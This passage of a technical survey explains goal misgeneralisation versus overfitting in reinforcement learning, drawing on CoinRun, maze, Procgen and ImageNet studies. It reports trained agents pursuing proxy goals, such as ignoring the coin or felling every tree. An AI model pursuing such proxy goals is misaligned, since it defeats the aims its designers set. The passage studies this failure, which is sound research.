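Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for paths that went efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that followed one memorised route and were otherwise random. They generated these paths by rule to imitate the two failures, so the result shows that the definition separates clear cases, but not that it would correctly classify the behaviour of real trained agents. Even in the corridor, it would be difficult to use the definition to distinguish the device "always move right" from the goal "reach cell 10", because both predict the same path. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge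 that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. For their trained agents, they instead proposed a plausible wrong goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally, and their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning.

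The extra condition matters when comparing two networks that both compute B, one of which receives only the agent's position as input, while the other also receives the coin's position but has learned to ignore it. Both agents walk to the wrong end, so both would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, if we grant that the walk is goal-directed. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, only the network that receives the coin's position can qualify, because a little further tuning might teach it to use that input. No amount of tuning would help the other network find the coin, so its failure is one of capability. Shah and colleagues make the same point about a flight-booking program that weighs only cost, stops and night travel, and so cannot pursue a goal that depends on any other feature. They call their account of capability provisional, and "a little further tuning" is a loose standard.

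In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a misgeneralising agent from Langosco and colleagues. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In tests on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. The distance to the cheese partly predicted its choice, and the agent was more drawn to the cheese when it was close by.

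Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. So the network represented the cheese's location and used it at least some of the time. The agent had learned something between going to the cheese and going to the corner, though "the agent learned to go to the corner" is still a useful summary of such a failure.

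### What the CoinRun critic learned

A value function's estimates are better evidence of what it has learned than the agent's behaviour, which has been the main evidence so far. Langosco and colleagues examined these estimates in CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for each episode. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

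It still collected many coins, for the same reason that an agent using B can. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, which suggests that most of the coins were on its route anyway. That agent could also end up jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents, making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced the actor slightly.

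They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage. This would have caused no error in training, where an agent at the end of a level was always about to get the coin. But the critic also gave a high value to the end of a level with no coin, where there was no reward to come, so it had learned something much like B.

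Langosco and colleagues then made attribution maps to find which parts of the image produced the high estimates. These maps show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps are weaker evidence than the averages. Their signs were hard to interpret (a buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the value), so Langosco and colleagues used only the size of the response. A response to small changes in pixels also need not match the effect of removing a whole object, which the comparison with and without the coin measured.

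The last test of the critic made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had been seeking the states its critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

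The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, or goals that matched the intended one only in training. The actor's was "move right" and the critic's was "be next to the end wall". The test also shows that the actor was moving right rather than going to the wall, two behaviours that would look the same if the wall were solid.

A critic can learn to use the features that matter. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a PPO critic trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a survival game. The experiment changed one part of the agent's observation at a time and left the rest fixed. The value the critic gave a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it, and the value it gave water depended on how thirsty the agent was. A likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that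 the agent's tools and thirst vary a great deal in ordinary play, so a critic that ignored them would have made large errors in training. In CoinRun, the critic could ignore the coin without increasing its training error.

### How actor and critic came apart

It may seem odd that an actor trained by a critic could disagree with it. In PPO, though, the critic influences the actor only during training, and the actor then chooses moves without consulting it. Suppose the critic's estimate falls from 9 at the wall to 5 just beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the TD error for that move is

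$$0 + 0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4.0,$$

so an update would make the move less likely. But the agent never passed through a wall in training, so no such update ever took place. The critic's estimates beyond the wall had no opportunity to affect the actor.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to prefer some functions over others. That may be part of the explanation, but the two also had to learn different things. In the corridor with the coin in cell 10, the correct action is "right" in every cell, so an actor needs no information about the agent's position. A critic does, because the correct value differs in each of the ten cells. In CoinRun, the wall is a good indicator of how far the agent has got. The easiest solution for the actor can therefore differ from the easiest for the critic, even when both use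 the same image-processing layers, as they did in Langosco and colleagues' agent.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to choose an action, but to predict the return it needs to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level it is in. Even a perfect summary of the values would not be enough to choose the right actions, because it need not record which parts are defective.

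They then compared agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had two separate ones, using Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. After separation, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's features became better at identifying which action the agent had taken between two moments (up 23%), and the critic's became worse (down 48%). These figures make it less surprising that an actor and a critic trained on the same levels should rely on different features, but they do not directly explain the permeable wall, because Langosco and colleagues' agent shared most of its network.

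When the policy and value function share a network, they compete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents with shared networks trained on 200 to 10,000 Procgen levels, and those that saw more levels generalised better but had higher value error at the end of training. The paper's explanation is that, with few levels, a shared network can predict values accurately by picking up incidental details that identify each level. Low value error in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will generalise.

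An accurate critic does not guarantee that the actor will pursue the right goal. If the agent in the coin corridor had A as its critic, its value estimates would be correct wherever the coin was placed. But an actor trained only with the coin in cell 10 could still have learned "always move right", and it would then walk away from a coin in cell 2. Langosco and colleagues also conclude that goal misgeneralisation could occur even when the critic has learned the true value function. This matters less for an agent that picks its moves directly from its value estimates, because A would lead it to the coin.

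### Why training settles on one function

If the intended goal and a proxy fit the training data equally well, other factors determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network tends to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal, gives more frequent feedback, or suits the network's design better.

Simplicity has the most developed theory. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the function $f$ that minimises

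$$K(f) + N \cdot D(f).$$

$K(f)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the function, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(f)$ is the number of extra bits per example needed to predict with $f$ instead of the true distribution. A more complicated function is preferred only if its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. Suppose B takes 20 bits to describe and A takes 30, because A also depends on the coin's position. If the coin is always in cell 10, $D$ is zero for both, so B is preferred by 10 bits however many examples there are. If the coin moved often enough for B to need an extra 0.01 bits per example, A would be preferred after 1,000 examples.

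Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below five, and the digit's colour gave a clue that worked in training but was unreliable elsewhere. With little data, the networks relied on the colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second version, the unreliable clue was a set of watermarks, which predicted the answer better than the shape in training but took a lot of data to learn. With more data, the networks switched from the shape to the watermarks. Across all the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

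The watermark result is important for value functions because more training data made the misgeneralisation worse. In practice, though, networks changed from one clue to another gradually, not all at once as the theory predicts, and Marty and colleagues expect real tasks, where clues overlap, to be messier. They also tested the theory only on classification, where the targets are fixed, unlike in TD learning.

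Which features are simple depends on the network. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. They trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the right answer. When both colours were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape. If the circle was large enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less reliable than the square. On artificial data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards available features, while linear models had very little. CoinRun's end wall is tall and its coin is small, so availability may be part of why the critic used the wall, although Langosco and colleagues did not test this by varying the sizes.

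A network can also learn a feature without relying on it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, even when researchers swapped the photograph. However, the paper examines the highest-ranking components of such networks and finds that the networks generally do respond internally to the photograph. The channels that tracked the cheese in Mini and colleagues' maze agent are a similar case. This is encouraging, because it should be easier to make a network use a feature it already has than to teach it a new one.

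Langosco and colleagues also studied a different game, in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so a value function that went up with the number of keys would have been accurate. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the frequency of feedback. Keys come before chests and are easier to get, so going for keys gives an agent more frequent signs of progress. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run a version in which only the frequency changed.

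Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world, where an agent earned a reward for apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps did not do this. Even in the shorter training episodes, apples earned a reward and shields never did, but an agent that preferred shields did well enough that this evidence against the wrong goal had little effect.

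A network's design can influence what an agent learns in ways that are hard to recognise from its behaviour. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it preferred colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a different explanation. Images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line using either channel alone. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose it over the yellow gem. Those agents appeared to prefer shape, but had probably learned to use the green channel.

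This explanation is incomplete. On plain backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line explained only a little over half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Colour also doesn't always matter more than shape, since Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in their maze agents. Still, the explanation shows how easily people can misdescribe what a network has learned if they assume it divides up an image as they would.

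Sometimes the random seed determines which object an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the same task with the same procedure, changing only the seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most of the agents solved the test mazes efficiently, but they did not all prefer the same object. In a larger batch of 512, only one agent remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. This is direct evidence of underspecification in reinforcement learning, and it limits what we can infer about one trained agent from testing another.

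Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which function training will produce. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal post about these experiments, suggests that simple goals have an advantage because they constrain fewer of a network's weights, so many more settings of the weights produce them and training is more likely to reach one. The post reports no experiments of its own, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. If so, counting the settings would not be enough, because a proxy learned early could already be earning full reward before the intended goal developed.

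## Hard cases, and whether these are two failures or one

In the coin corridor, overfitting and misgeneralisation are easy to tell apart because the training distribution is simple to describe, with the coin always in cell 10. In real experiments, it is often unclear what the training distribution is or what would count as a fresh example from it.

### How many levels make a sample

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and others on a practically unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the far right. These are the results for the better of their two main network designs:

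| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 levels, an agent spends about 2.56 million steps on each one, so it can easily learn the details of particular levels. Cobbe and colleagues call the gap between the two columns overfitting. In a maze game, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 mazes, and closing it took 128,000.

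The 100-level agent would solve about 99% of new episodes of the same 100 levels. If $P$ is the uniform distribution over those levels, these episodes are fresh data from $P$, so the agent passes a proper test and its failure on new levels is misgeneralisation. If $P$ is the distribution over all levels the generator can produce, the agent has learned from a sample of 100 levels, and the same failure is overfitting.

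So the verdict depends on which distribution we mean. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a notation that makes this choice explicit. Each level has a context, such as the seed that generates it, and the designer states which contexts the agent trains on, which it is tested on, and with what probabilities. In the usual Procgen set-up, the agent trains on 200 seeds with equal probability and is tested on the full set of seeds.

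"Overfitting" is the more useful description of what happened to Cobbe and colleagues' agents. The researchers drew levels at random from a generator, and the table shows that drawing more solved the problem. The survey contrasts this with domain generalisation, where the training and test environments come from different distributions, as when a robot trains in simulation then works in a real building. It also notes that a small gap proves little by itself, since an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero.

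### The unit of splitting

The same choice arises for a critic. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from Ninja, another Procgen game. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, but one has a black background and takes the agent 24 steps to finish, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. With a reward of 10 for finishing and a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. A critic can predict both values correctly by associating black backgrounds with higher values.

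Now suppose that new levels are equally likely to be short or long, whatever their background. On their opening scenes, the colour rule has a mean squared error of about 1.6, while always predicting 7.0 has an error of about 0.8. The colour rule overfits, because it does better than the constant prediction on the training levels but worse on new ones. But if the tester holds out random frames from the two training levels, the colour rule looks perfect on those too.

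A PPO critic trained on 200 levels showed signs of this. Its estimates rose almost linearly over the course of a level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. A critic trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

Testing on held-out frames from training levels is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test examples gets into training. Testing AlphaGo's value network on positions from its training games is another example. The same problem occurs in medical research. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* trained a network to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from recordings of brain activity. The network scored 99.8% on the test when segments from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Such a network can do well by recognising patients it has already seen.

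*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to reproduce a published brain-scan result. Accuracy came much closer to the original figures when the data were split by slice instead of by patient. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of the studies it covered used image slices or patches, and that few of those reported whether they had kept patients separate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found 20 papers from 17 fields that reported errors of this general kind, affecting 329 studies.

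### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that rely on parts of the image that don't affect how the game works. In one example, an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* earned reward for moving right, and was trained on 47 levels and tested on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other scenery. Because a level plays out the same way each time, the timer shows roughly how far the agent has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training.

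When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are modest but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was about 40.

If $P$ is the distribution over levels, this is overfitting, as its name implies, although it looks like misgeneralisation because the agent uses a feature that happened to go along with progress. Song and colleagues divide each observation into a part $f$ that has the same meaning in every level and a part $g_\theta$ that changes with the level $\theta$. In a linear control problem with only one training level, a controller can take a share $\alpha$ of its signal from $f$ and the remaining $1 - \alpha$ from $g_\theta$, and it behaves identically for every $\alpha$, so the problem is underspecified. Across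 the whole distribution of levels, however, only $\alpha = 1$ is optimal, and a large enough sample of levels would reveal that.

Training on more levels discourages an agent from relying on the timer in Sonic but not from relying on the end wall in CoinRun, though the two mistakes look similar. The same timer reading calls for different moves in different Sonic levels, so the timer becomes a worse guide as levels are added. The CoinRun generator puts a wall next to the coin in every level, so the wall remains a reliable guide to the coin however many of those levels the agent sees.

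Sonic does not fit the theory neatly. It has a fixed set of levels and no generator to produce more, so it is partly a matter of convention whether the 11 test levels count as fresh draws from the same distribution as the training levels.

### Memorising the exceptions

Memorising can also make a network rely more on a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers on two data sets with a misleading clue. The first task was to identify celebrities with blond hair, very few of whom were men. The second was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most birds appeared against the matching background. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training and measured the error on the worst-performing group.

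| Data set | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The large models fitted every training example, including the blond men and the waterbirds on land. Their average error on fresh data was lower than the small models', but their worst-group error was much higher.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In their simulated data, the shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of 3,000 examples. The genuine feature was noisy, and their settings imply that even the best use of it would misclassify about 16%. A model therefore has 300 exceptions to memorise if it relies on the shortcut, and about 480 if it relies on the genuine feature. Small models can't memorise either set, and with the rare groups weighted up,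 relying on the shortcut raises their training loss too much. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did best when the groups were equal in size.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorising. They trained a classifier on data where a shortcut was easy to learn and right 90% of the time, while the genuine feature was always informative but slower to learn. When the inputs contained only these two features, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then the genuine feature, because that was the only way to fit the remaining 10%. When each input also contained random noise that could identify it, the classifier used the noise to memorise the exceptions, which brought its training error to zero and left no pressure to learn the genuine feature.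 They proved that a linear classifier trained on the noisy inputs follows the shortcut on every new example, in the limit of large samples and under some further conditions.

They also built a training method that puts more weight on examples a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity pictures from 54.3% to 89.9% without using group labels, though average accuracy fell by about three points. On a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose by less than one point, so memorising is unlikely to explain every case.

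These models are hard to give a single label. Suppose a classifier fits its whole training sample but gets 60% of new examples from a rare group wrong, and all other new examples right. If the group makes up 10% of the training distribution $P$, the error on fresh data from $P$ is 6%. If it makes up half of the distribution in use, $Q$, the error there is 30%. The sample error is zero, so the gap from the sample to $P$ is 6 points, and the gap from $P$ to $Q$ is 24 points. All three figures arise from the same behaviour, in which the classifier memorises exceptions and follows the shortcut elsewhere.

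By the definition used here, the 6 points count as overfitting only if some available function would do better on $P$. Sagawa and colleagues' small models did worse on average, so the large models didn't overfit relative to them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in which using a shortcut can lower the error on the training distribution. $P$ also contains some examples from the rare group, so this isn't misgeneralisation in its purest form, where $P$ has no examples that could correct the function.

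These results are all about classifiers, but a critic could plausibly do the same. If the coin were away from the end in two of 100 CoinRun levels, a critic could memorise those two by their backgrounds and keep using the wall for the rest.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In the cases above, the source of fresh data was clear, but *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* shows how hard fresh data can be to get. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for about a decade, and many suspected this had caused a large adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

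Newer models lost less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. If reuse of the test set were the main cause, they should have lost more, because their designers had more past results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one dropped from 93.5% to 85.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is a shift in distribution. They acknowledge that reuse could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which this comparison wouldn't detect. The earlier *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) also put the remaining gap down to a small shift.

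A small change in procedure produced a shift of this size. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of photographs, all with correct labels, but varied how many annotators had to agree that a picture matched its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match it most closely, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the strictest.

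Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the closest match was less close than it seemed. About ten annotators had judged each picture, so the measured agreement was noisy. The candidate pool contained many poor pictures, and some scored high by luck, so choosing pictures by score let in some that were harder than they appeared. When 40 new annotators judged each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

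The correction strengthens the case that shift rather than reuse caused most of the drop. It also makes much of the drop weak evidence of how models would do on new photographs chosen in exactly the old way. A lower score on new data is evidence of overfitting only if the data come from the same distribution as the original test set.

### Is misgeneralisation just overfitting to too few environments?

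These cases suggest an objection to the distinction between overfitting and misgeneralisation. If an agent that has seen only 100 levels overfits to those levels, perhaps an agent that has seen coins only at the right-hand end overfits to that position. It has trained on 100,000 levels but has, in effect, sampled only one coin position. On this view, the only failure is too little variety in the sample, and we call it misgeneralisation when we have described the training distribution too narrowly.

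The objection is right that we can always describe a wider distribution, but the training data here was not randomly sampled from it. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99.9% of the wider distribution's levels. The probability of finding it there in all of 100,000 randomly drawn levels is less than one in $10^{43}$. The bounds on overfitting assume random draws from $P$, so they guarantee nothing about a wider distribution that nobody sampled.

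The remedies also differ, even within one game, CoinRun. With 16,000 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues' agents did almost as well on new levels as on old ones. Langosco and colleagues used the same training algorithm and a similar network on 100,000 levels, and their agent still ignored the coin. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or 2,000 levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

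The objection is partly right. Once the designers add those levels, their coin positions are part of the training distribution, and any remaining mistakes caused by too few examples are overfitting. So a designer who can sample from the wider distribution can turn misgeneralisation into overfitting, which is easier to fix. Designers may not be able to do this for a robot that moves from simulation to a real building.

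Without such samples, the designer has to assume something about how environments differ. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that one could construct problems where transfer to new contexts is impossible without strong knowledge of them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rewards and dynamics change smoothly between environments, and uses a linear approximation around a training environment to generate data for nearby ones. This may work well for a slightly heavier robot arm, but would help little if the reward switched from one object to another.

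### Can a value be wrong if nobody defined the reward?

A second objection is that "wrong" may have no meaning outside the training distribution. The best example is Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which trained on yellow lines and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of the time, $n = 102$, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). At least three reward functions fit its training equally well:

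| Reward function | Value of reaching the gem | Value of reaching the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for any yellow object | 10 | 0 |
| 10 for any line | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for yellow lines only | 0 | 0 |

The agent's choice is right under the first, wrong under the second and pointless under the third. Neither training nor common sense settles which one applies. Langosco and colleagues call the choice goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

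The agent may not have been choosing between colour and shape. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. In some mazes the agent may have gone to the only object it could see. Their simplified version removed this difference, and the first agent they trained on it still preferred the gem, so visibility can't be the whole explanation.

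The objection therefore holds for the gem until somebody specifies the reward, because a state has a true value only when the rewards, the dynamics and the policy are all defined. In most of the examples so far, all three are defined. CoinRun rewards only the coin, wherever it is, so the critic that gave a high value to the end of a level with no coin was wrong. The test for misgeneralisation is whether the target is defined on the new inputs, even if the training data contain no evidence about it.

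### Does continual learning remove the boundary?

The third objection is about agents that never stop learning. The definitions compare a training distribution with a distribution in use, but an agent that learns from everything it does seems to have only one stream of experience. It could correct each mistake as it goes.

Shah and colleagues reply that the boundary between training and test moves with the agent, so that at any moment its past experience is the training data and its current situation is the test. They illustrate this with a grid world that is never reset, in which an agent learns continuously and earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop more slowly when they become scarce.

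At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. Getting better at chopping always brought more reward, which fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Eventually the agent became skilled enough to cut down almost everything, and in most copies of the environment the trees disappeared. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

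The agent caused the shift itself. While it was unskilled, it rarely reached a state with only one or two trees, so a value function fitted to its experience would have had little evidence about such states until after the damage was done.

In the version where trees always grow back eventually, the agent did learn in the end, so its failure could fairly be called slow learning. In another version, Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and after that no further learning could help. Continual learning can repair misgeneralisation if the agent can recover from its mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

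### Questions for telling them apart

Three questions help to diagnose a particular failure, once the tester has named the distribution and the unit to sample, such as whole levels instead of frames:

| Question | Overfitting | Misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Is error on fresh data from the same source higher than it need be? | Yes | No |
| Does more data from that source reduce the error in use? | Usually | Little, and it can make things worse |
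| Does the error appear when one feature that went along with reward in training changes by itself? | Sometimes, as with Ninja's backgrounds | Yes, if it is the feature the function relies on |

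## Why reinforcement learning turns value errors into failures

An agent's value estimates influence its actions, and its actions influence which states it reaches. Learning can therefore lead the agent away from the data its value function was trained on and towards the inputs where that function is most wrong. An image classifier that misgeneralises also gives wrong labels to unfamiliar photographs, but its labels do not affect which photographs it receives next.

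### How learning changes the inputs

The effect is easiest to study in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never collects more. This suits hospitals and chemical plants, which have plenty of records but can't let a half-trained agent experiment. Researchers call the policy that produced the records the behaviour policy. A successful learner has to leave its training distribution because, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the aim is to find a policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy, and preferably better.

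An agent that acts differently from its data reaches new states. Levine and colleagues illustrate how mistakes can then compound with a result about imitation, where an agent learns from states labelled with the best action. Suppose its policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. Once a mistake takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, nothing limits its error rate there, and it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the $H$ steps and lead to up to $H$ more, so the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes is $H^2\epsilon$, up to a constant factor. If the labelled states instead come from the agent's own policy, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the two guarantees are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants.

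Actions missing from the data cause problems during offline training, before anyone uses the agent, because their value estimates enter the training targets. The Q-learning target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ depends on estimates for every action available in $s'$, and the data may contain only one of them. Levine and colleagues note that unfamiliar states do no harm at this stage, since the states in the targets all come from the data.

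Among unfamiliar actions, the learner picks the ones with the highest estimates, so the errors it acts on are mostly overestimates. If a value function badly overrates one action in a hundred and is right about the rest, its average error is low, but an agent that maximises over all hundred will choose the overrated one. Regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy, can therefore be high even when average error is low. Training a policy against a learned reward model creates the same problem.

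Finally, the environment can change for reasons unrelated to the learner. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a simulated polymer reactor on records from conventional controllers. They warn that a learned controller can fail in a real plant because of disturbances absent from such records.

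### The bias of the maximum

Taking a maximum produces overestimates even when each individual estimate is right on average. Suppose a state has $m$ equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between $-e$ and $e$. First rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. The largest is below $u$ only if all $m$ are, which has probability $u^m$, so its average is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot m u^{m-1}\,du = \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

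Stretching the range back to $[-e, e]$ gives the expected error of the maximum:

$$2e\,\frac{m}{m+1} - e = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

This is $0.33e$ for two actions, $0.82e$ for ten and $0.98e$ for a hundred.

Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and each round of fitting adds fresh errors of this kind. If the targets in one round are too high by $b$ on average, the targets in the next are too high by $\gamma(b + 0.82e)$. If the initial targets are unbiased and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bias is $0.74e$ after one round, $1.40e$ after two and $2.00e$ after three, and it approaches $7.4e$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it approaches $81e$.

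This bias can change decisions because it is larger where there are more actions or noisier estimates. Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of $0.5e$ or move to a state where all ten actions are worth 0. It values moving at $0.74e$ on average, and it wrongly moves about 92% of the time.

More data of the same kind reduces this bias. If each estimate averages $n$ independent returns, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the bias of the maximum shrinks with it. Double Q-learning also reduces the bias, by using one set of estimates to choose the action and a second set to value it. If the two sets are independent, an action overestimated in the first is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second.

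### Errors that more data does not remove

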